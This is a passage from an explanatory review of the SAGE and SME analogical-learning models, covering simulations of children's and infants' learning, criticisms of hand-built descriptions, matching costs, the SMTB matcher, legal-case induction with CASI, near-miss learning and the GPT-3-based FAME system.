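Kandaswamy, Forbus and Gentner's *Modeling Learning via Progressive Alignment using Interim Generalizations* (2014) introduced it to simulate a study of pattern matching by Laura Kotovsky and Gentner. Children saw a row of shapes, such as a symmetrical one, and chose which of two other rows was more like it. One choice had the same pattern, and the other had that choice's shapes in a jumbled order. The matching row could differ from the first in dimension (shade instead of size), polarity (the pattern reversed), or both. Nobody told the children whether they were right.

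| Difference from the first row | Four-year-olds correct | Model correct | Model wrong | Model undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Polarity | 49% | 0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Dimension | 49% | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Both | 48% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |

The children had to choose, so a fair comparison splits the model's undecided cases evenly, which gives it 100%, 6%, 69% and 50%. Both the children and the model did best in the first condition. In the second, however, the children were guessing, while the model was nearly always wrong. Kandaswamy and colleagues call the results "qualitatively consistent" with the children's and suggest that a stricter criterion for a clear choice would remove the systematic error.

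Their second simulation concerns learning. Kotovsky and Gentner had found that four-year-olds matched patterns across dimensions better after eight easy comparisons, some of size and some of shade, than after eight of size alone. In the model, an easy comparison leaves a generalization in working memory. When a similar row appears, the program keeps only the statements that overlap with that generalization, which removes distracting detail. If the two choices still score about the same, it rewrites "darker than" as "greater than" applied to darkness, and "bigger than" as "greater than" applied to area. The two relations can then match. After mixed practice, the model got every cross-dimension item right. After practice with size alone, it got half right and left the other half undecided.

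The simulation reproduces the direction of the children's improvement and offers a possible mechanism for it. It does not match the size of the improvement, and Kandaswamy and colleagues write that it performs too well. They also set its three parameters, including an assimilation threshold of 0.95 and a limit of five items, based on pilot runs.

### Stories about false beliefs

*Towards a Computational Analogical Theory of Mind* (Rabkina, McFate and colleagues, 2017) applies SageWM to a harder kind of learning, understanding that another person can believe something false. It simulates a study in which preschool children heard three stories. In the first two, someone guessed correctly what was in a box, such as cereal in a cereal box. In the third, the guess was wrong because a crayon box held rocks. One group heard stories with closely matching wording and structure, and the other heard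 stories that were hard to align. On three tests of false belief, the first group gained 0.75 points out of 3 on average, and the second gained 0.23.

In the simulation, the two closely matched true-belief stories scored 0.075 and merged into a generalization. The false-belief story then matched the generalization almost as well, and the researchers told the program that this match was wrong. The program treats a wrong match about as strong as the last correct one as a surprise, and searches long-term memory for a better comparison. The hard-to-align stories scored only 0.0014 and did not merge, so there was no surprise, and the program could solve only the test that most resembled the training stories. Even on that test it depended on the recency rule, because the first true-belief story matched equally well and would have led to the wrong answer.

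Rabkina and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01. Any value between 0.0014 and 0.066 would have separated the groups in the same way, so the result doesn't depend on finely tuning the threshold. At 0.95, though, no stories would have merged in either group. The researchers also wrote the "memories" themselves, including one about a magician whose hat turns out to be empty. Which further test the program could solve depended on which memory it retrieved. The researchers then checked by hand whether its inferences would answer the questions.

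The simulation leads to two testable predictions. Neither group should learn if the false-belief story comes first, and children who hear the closely matched stories should remember the lesson longer. Rabkina and colleagues leave both predictions to future experiments.

### Why fewer pairs can teach more

Erin Anderson and colleagues showed three-month-olds pairs of toys that were either all identical or all different. Infants who saw two pairs, repeated in alternation, later looked longer at pairs of new toys that broke the relation, but infants who saw six pairs showed no sign of learning it. This is surprising because most theories of learning predict that more variety helps.

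In *Simulating Infant Visual Learning by Comparison* (2020), Chen, Forbus and colleagues reproduced both outcomes with SageWM, using descriptions that CogSketch produced from photographs of the toys. They assumed that infants take in an object slowly. The model records the outline and colours on the first exposure, and the parts and their arrangement on the second. It compares the two toys only on the third, when it adds a statement that they are the same or different. With two alternating pairs, each pair appears three times, so the model makes this comparison. With six pairs, no toy appears in more than two of them, so SageWM never makes the comparison and has no relation to generalize.

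The assumption about exposures thus produces the contrast before SageWM learns anything. Almost any learner would fail in the first condition if its input included no information about sameness. The simulation shows that slow perception could explain the infants' behaviour, as Anderson and colleagues proposed, but it provides little evidence that infants generalize as SageWM does.

### What a fit can show

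Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that hand-coded descriptions and purpose-built processes give modellers "enormous latitude" to obtain whatever outcome they want. To limit this latitude, they use a program to compute the descriptions from the stimuli, and they build the model from components already used to simulate other findings. Kandaswamy (2016) likewise used sketches and simplified English in three simulations of child development "to reduce tailorability".

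Reusing SME constrains the simulations. It was not designed for infants looking at toys, and it gains some credibility from also handling stories and rows of shapes. But the constraint applies only to the matching procedure, and the results above also depend heavily on MAGI's statements about similarity, the three-step schedule of perception, the invented memories, and a threshold of 0.95 in two SageWM simulations and 0.01 in the third. Each simulation also has very little to fit, usually just that one group of children did better than another. With so many choices and so few outcomes, a fit shows only that analogical generalization could produce the behaviour. Showing that children actually learn this way would require predictions fixed in advance, with the encoding and thresholds carried over unchanged from an earlier task.

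The group's best-known comparison with adults uses a model built from CogSketch and SME, not SAGE. Gentner and Forbus report that this model scores at the 61st percentile on Raven's progressive matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the figure that completes a grid. The score is impressive evidence for the drawing descriptions and the matcher, but the model solves each problem by comparing the figures in it rather than learning a concept from a series of examples.

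Sketch recognition does use SAGE, but there is little evidence comparing it with people. The PHAL paper gives no human score for the colouring-book drawings, so PHAL's accuracy on them can't be compared with people's. On TU Berlin, PHAL comes within about three percentage points of people, but it could still make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues (2023) show two sketches that PHAL got wrong, an aeroplane from the front and the face of a bear, and note that the training set contained no such views.

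## Where do SAGE's descriptions come from, and how far does it scale?

SAGE can only learn from what its cases describe, so what it learns depends partly on how they are described. The oldest objection to structure mapping is about this dependence. In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that the people who wrote SME's inputs had already found the analogy. They wrote that in such descriptions "the common structure is immediately apparent" (quoted in Jacob, Shani and Shahaf, *FAME*, 2023).

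Jacob and colleagues also reprint a typical input, the one SME used to compare the solar system with Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom. It contains eleven expressions about the solar system and nine about the atom. Five have the same form in both: the masses of the two bodies, the fact that one mass is greater, the attraction between the bodies, and the revolution of one around the other. On the critics' view, Rutherford's insight was to think of the atom in these terms at all, and SME's input already contained that insight.

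Chalmers and his co-authors also made a stronger claim, that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought "even in principle". They preferred Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that solves analogies between strings of letters. Copycat starts with a sparse description of each string and adds to it during the comparison, so its description of one string depends on the others.

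Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that SME's inputs usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches as well as useful ones. The solar-system description, for example, includes the temperatures of the sun and the planet, which have no counterpart in the atom. They added that some of the inputs came from other programs that had computed them for other purposes. They accepted that people alternate between building descriptions and comparing them, but saw no reason why a program with separate parts for building and comparing could not do the same.

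Their example was PHINEAS, a 1980s program that used SME to learn physics. Given the temperature changes of a hot brick in cold water, PHINEAS could not explain them with its existing theories, none of which dealt with heat. It then retrieved a case in which flowing liquid evened out two pressures, used SME to align the two behaviours, and proposed a new process in which temperature plays the role of pressure. The new process was incomplete because nothing in the brick's behaviour showed what corresponds to the liquid, so PHINEAS had to keep building the description after the comparison.

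Gentner and Forbus wrote in 2025 that researchers hand-coded most of SME's early inputs, but that other systems have computed most of its inputs for the past two decades. But Jacob and colleagues write that inputs from sketches and simulators still take a great deal of knowledge engineering, which makes them hard to scale.

### What the researchers decide for CogSketch

The 2019 experiments on digits and colouring-book drawings still required a lot of engineering. Chen and colleagues had CogSketch find the closed outlines in each image and cut them into simpler segments. Each cut has to satisfy several numerical conditions, which the researchers tuned on pilot data. For example, the angles at its two ends must add up to less than 3.05 radians (about 175 degrees), and the cut must be shorter than a sixth of the outline's perimeter.

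Chen and colleagues then chose eight candidate attributes for describing the segments, such as roundness, elongation, orientation and relative area. They chose these after looking at the datasets and drawing on Irving Biederman's theory that people see objects as combinations of simple shapes. They used a greedy search to select the five attributes that best distinguished the categories, and preset thresholds to convert each measurement into a rough size such as "small", "medium" or "large". They left out the other three attributes because describing segments in more detail requires more training examples.

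The 1992 objection no longer applies in its original form, because nobody wrote the descriptions of 10,000 test digits by hand, so nobody could have arranged the matches in advance. But the researchers still chose the vocabulary with these drawings in mind. Picking the attributes that best separate the categories is itself a kind of learning, and it happens before SAGE receives its first example. Neural network designers also make choices, but a convolutional network learns its filters from the training images, while SAGE can only use the attributes it is given.

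Some of SAGE's errors came from the way CogSketch described the digits. CogSketch sometimes described both a 2 and a 5 as two curves joined in the middle, and SAGE often confused them. SAGE also mistook some 9s for 4s, because the chosen attributes did not always distinguish the round loop of a 9 from the triangle of a 4. Chen and colleagues proposed using SAGE's statistics to help choose the attributes for later drawings. The description would then depend partly on the comparisons, which is close to what the critics had asked for in 1992.

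### The cost of matching

CogSketch could avoid some of these losses by including more detail in its descriptions, but larger cases take much longer to match. There are n! ways to pair n items with n others one-to-one, or about 3.6 million for ten items and 2.4 billion billion for twenty. If each pairing had a fixed value, a standard algorithm could find the best combination quickly. In structure mapping, however, the value of a pairing depends on the others. Pairing the beaker with the coffee has a higher value once the vial is paired with the ice cube, because both pairings support the match between the two "flow" relations.

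Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026), in *SMTB*, compare structure mapping to the quadratic assignment problem, a hard problem in optimisation. They say structure mapping is arguably harder, because a relation can connect more than two things and can itself be part of another relation.

In the water and heat example, a program would start with a mistake if it rated each pairing by all the statements that might support it and accepted the highest rating first. Water and coffee would get 2.00, because both are liquids, while the correct pairing, beaker and coffee, would get only 1.67. SME also merges greedily instead of examining every combination, but it reduces this risk by merging whole clusters of pairings, from up to three different starting points.

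Even so, large cases are slow. McLure (2019), in *Toward Automated Sketching Collaborators*, a dissertation from Forbus's group, timed SME on two fairly simple sketches of tables:

| Description | Facts per sketch | Time for one match |
|---|---|---|
| Closed shapes only | about 300 | about 3 seconds |
| Edges only | about 1,000 | about 8 minutes |
| Both | about 1,500 | about 22 minutes |

If n is the number of facts, then under the published bound of n² log n, a fivefold increase in n should multiply the time by about 32. Here the time rose about 440-fold. The three descriptions differ in kind as well as in size, so this isn't a clean test of the bound, but it shows that the formula is a poor guide to waiting times.

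Storage was a problem too. McLure used only 25 of the 250 categories in the TU Berlin sketch collection because of "scalability issues". Describing the edges in all the sketches took about 20 million statements, and the group's database became too slow after several million. Many of the statements came from textures such as cross-hatching, where CogSketch records relations between many tiny neighbouring shapes. McLure's largest experiments, which covered many conditions, ran for most of a week on 20 machines.

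To fix this, he limited each case to a fixed number of facts, starting with the parts that cover the most ink not yet described. A limit of 100 facts, with both edges and closed shapes, worked best on the 25 categories. But the filter treats each drawing separately, so it can keep a part in one drawing and discard its counterpart in the other. SME pairs as much as it can, and in one comparison of two flowers it matched the centre of the first with a petal of the second. PHAL, which gives each part of a drawing its own small case, later handled all 250 categories.

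### A faster matcher

Weitekamp and MacLellan's alternative to SME, called SMTB (structure-mapping with tight bounds), builds a mapping one pair at a time, estimating how much each candidate pair could still add to the final score. In one of their examples, the statements that might support the first candidate are worth 4/3, but half of that depends on pairings that exclude each other, so the candidate can add only 2/3. The second candidate's support is worth 1, and all of it is compatible. SMTB looks one step ahead, detects the conflict and chooses the second candidate.

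A test compared SMTB with SME on 5,845 pairs of cases from earlier research with SME. SMTB was 5 to 15 times faster. With fewer than 64 entities, the quality of the mappings was almost the same. Above 128 entities, SMTB's mappings scored 1.52 times as high as SME's on SME's own measure, so a difference in goals cannot explain the result. Part of the speed advantage may come from the programming language, since SMTB is written in C++ and SME in Lisp. The timings also leave out the time spent translating the cases into SMTB's format.

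Nearly all the improvement in quality came from 1,137 pairs of physics problems, whose descriptions are long and deeply nested. On these pairs, SMTB matched an average of 23.0 expressions per pair, while SME matched 13.3. On two collections of small visual puzzles, SMTB scored about 1 to 3% lower than SME on SME's measure.

The two researchers also identify matches that SME cannot make even with unlimited time. Suppose a student sees the line 4x + 1 = 3² followed by 4x + 1 = 9. SME aligns the two left-hand sides but not the whole equations, because it matches two statements only if everything inside them also matches. The 3 and the 2 in 3² have no counterparts in 9, so the match between the two equals signs fails. SME therefore does not detect that the equations have the same structure and differ only on the right. SMTB lets the equals signs correspond anyway and pairs 3² with 9, if the user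 allows a power to match a number.

Weitekamp and MacLellan are criticizing SME, not symbolic AI or learning by analogy. They build simulated students that learn from a dozen or fewer practice problems, and they argue that symbolic systems often learn much faster than neural ones and produce knowledge people can interpret. They want better tools for the same kind of research.

Weitekamp and MacLellan's results could matter for SAGE because it uses SME's score to decide what to merge. If SME misses part of a match between two similar examples, their score will be too low and SAGE may not merge them. But Weitekamp and MacLellan compared only the mappings, so it is unknown whether SAGE would learn better concepts with their matcher.

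They also point out that SME has little to guide its matching when a description is flat, with no statements about other statements, such as "this caused that". SME's clusters then shrink to single matches. Forbus's group ran into a related problem when it applied SAGE to court cases.

### Merging the wrong examples

Published criticism of SAGE is scarce, and the most detailed comes from the group that built it. In *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* (2022), Blass and Forbus tried to have SAGE learn what counts as trespass from 29 Illinois cases. In one, a motorcyclist rides into a bank's car park at night, hits a chain and dies. In another, a man destroys a fence that stands partly on his neighbour's land, and the neighbour's father later dies. The trespasser is the plaintiff in the first case and the defendant in the second, but SME paired the two plaintiffs because both own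 something. The deaths in both cases also contributed to the error.

No assimilation threshold solved the problem. At 0.1, only three of the 29 cases merged. At 0.01, more merged, but the generalizations left out the facts that define trespass. At zero, SAGE put everything into one useless generalization.

The descriptions were partly to blame. The group's language program had translated simplified versions of the court texts into statements, but it could not express the complex links between the facts and the verdict. It also used different relations for the same role, such as "doneBy" in one case and "performedBy" in another, and SME does not treat these as identical. So when a program writes the descriptions and nobody arranges them to match, SME can miss an analogy that a lawyer would see. This result supports the critics of 1992 more than the sketch experiments do.

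Blass and Forbus changed the test for merging and called the new method CASI. It works in four steps:

1. CASI removes the legal conclusion from the new case, for instance that the plaintiff trespassed on the car park.
2. It retrieves a similar case whose conclusion is known, and SME aligns the two.
3. CASI checks whether the alignment would lead SME to infer the missing conclusion.
4. If so, SAGE merges the cases. If not, CASI tries another alignment or another stored case, and leaves the new case unmerged if none works.

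None of the five trespass generalizations from plain SAGE contained all the facts the law requires, but four of the nine from CASI did. For assault and battery, each method produced two correct generalizations.

Blass and Forbus then used the generalizations to judge 100 cases, leaving each one out of training in turn. One program reasoned by analogy and upheld a claim if the new case was missing at most a set number of the generalization's facts. It had six attempts to find the right answer. The other program turned the generalizations into logical rules.

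| How the program judged cases | Correct with SAGE | Correct with CASI |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy, no missing facts allowed | 31 | 35 |
| Analogy, one missing fact allowed | 33 | 47 |
| Analogy, two missing facts allowed | 36 | 58 |
| Rules | 48 | 47 |

Only the differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant. Even 58 is a low score. The claim succeeded in 71 of the 100 cases, so a program that upheld every claim would get more verdicts right, although it could not identify the facts that justified them. CASI also requires the form of the conclusion in advance, and it takes longer than SAGE. Its inventors do not present it as a model of human learning, so any accuracy it adds is not evidence that SAGE learns as people do.

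SAGE can also misclassify a new example because of similarity, since a bridge may closely resemble an arch. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) describes ALIGN, a program that learns from near-misses. Patrick Winston's original near-miss learner of 1970 needed a teacher to pick them out, but ALIGN finds its own by retrieving training examples that are very similar to the new one but have a different label.

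If an arch and a bridge form such a pair, a feature that only the arch has may be required for arches, and a feature that only the bridge has may be forbidden. When SAGE merges more arches, ALIGN drops any required feature that some arch lacks and any forbidden feature that some arch has. To classify a new drawing, ALIGN retrieves the most similar examples and rejects a label if the drawing violates one of that label's conditions.

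On 44 sketches of arches, bridges, limbs and simple figures, SAGE without near-misses got 55% right. ALIGN improved on this by 7%, or about three sketches if the figure means percentage points. On 60 regions of a game map, such as bays and peninsulas, ALIGN got 77% right and SAGE 62%. Both are the best results from a range of thresholds tried on the test data, so they may be somewhat too high.

The same experiments did not show that merging, the step that distinguishes SAGE from simple retrieval, improves accuracy. A version that stored every example without merging any also got 55% on the sketches, and its 53% on the maps was not significantly worse than SAGE's 62%. McLure and colleagues suggest that the sketch categories were too small for merging to help, as some had only four examples.

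McLure later found in a dissertation that near-misses help "in moderation". Support vector machines applied to SAGE's generalizations were more accurate and more stable than either near-misses or similarity alone, and stored no more data. In those tests, SAGE was most useful for organising the examples, and a statistical method was better at drawing the boundaries between categories.

### Neural networks as a source of descriptions

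A neural network can do some of the describing. Gentner and Forbus list several combinations: deep-learning vision systems that find objects for CogSketch, large language models that help a symbolic program learn by reading, and a version of SME that uses vectors of numbers to judge how similar two items are. The result depends heavily on the network. In the photograph experiment described earlier, the score fell sharply when a network was used to find the objects.

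Jacob and colleagues went further with FAME, which uses its own matching algorithm in place of SME. A user types only the names of the things to compare, such as "sun" and "planet" on one side and "nucleus" and "electron" on the other. FAME collects relations between them from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and from databases and search-engine suggestions. Another neural network rates how close two phrases are in meaning, so "revolve around" can match "orbit". Matching by meaning might have helped with "doneBy" and "performedBy" in the court cases.

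FAME found the complete correct mapping in 77.8% of its larger problems, where guessing would average 13.1%. Without GPT-3, its accuracy on these problems fell to 66.7%. On simple problems, it fell from 85% to 57.5% when the subjects were closely related, and from 77.5% to 50%, the same as guessing, when they were distant.

This removes most of the hand-coding, but it weakens two of the claims for analogical learning. The descriptions now depend on a model trained on enormous amounts of text, so the system as a whole no longer learns from few examples. A person can still read the relations that FAME used, but cannot see how GPT-3 arrived at them. The 1992 objection also applies in a new form. Many textbooks compare the atom to the solar system, and a language model may describe the two in matching terms because its training text did.

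Gentner and Forbus consider it an open question whether generative AI can process analogies without a symbolic system, and they cite no experiments on it. FAME doesn't answer it, because GPT-3 supplied the relations and a separate algorithm aligned them. Blass and Forbus did test a language model, legalBERT, on its own, and it chose the right outcome in 33 of their 100 court cases. But legalBERT isn't generative and is far weaker than current models, so its score is poor evidence of what those models can do.

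Even if a model solved unfamiliar analogies reliably, that would not show that it aligns relations internally as structure mapping describes. For SAGE as a practical tool, though, the model's performance would matter more than its mechanism. SME would no longer be the only way to make the comparison, and the case for SAGE would rest more on the explicit record it keeps of what its examples have in common.
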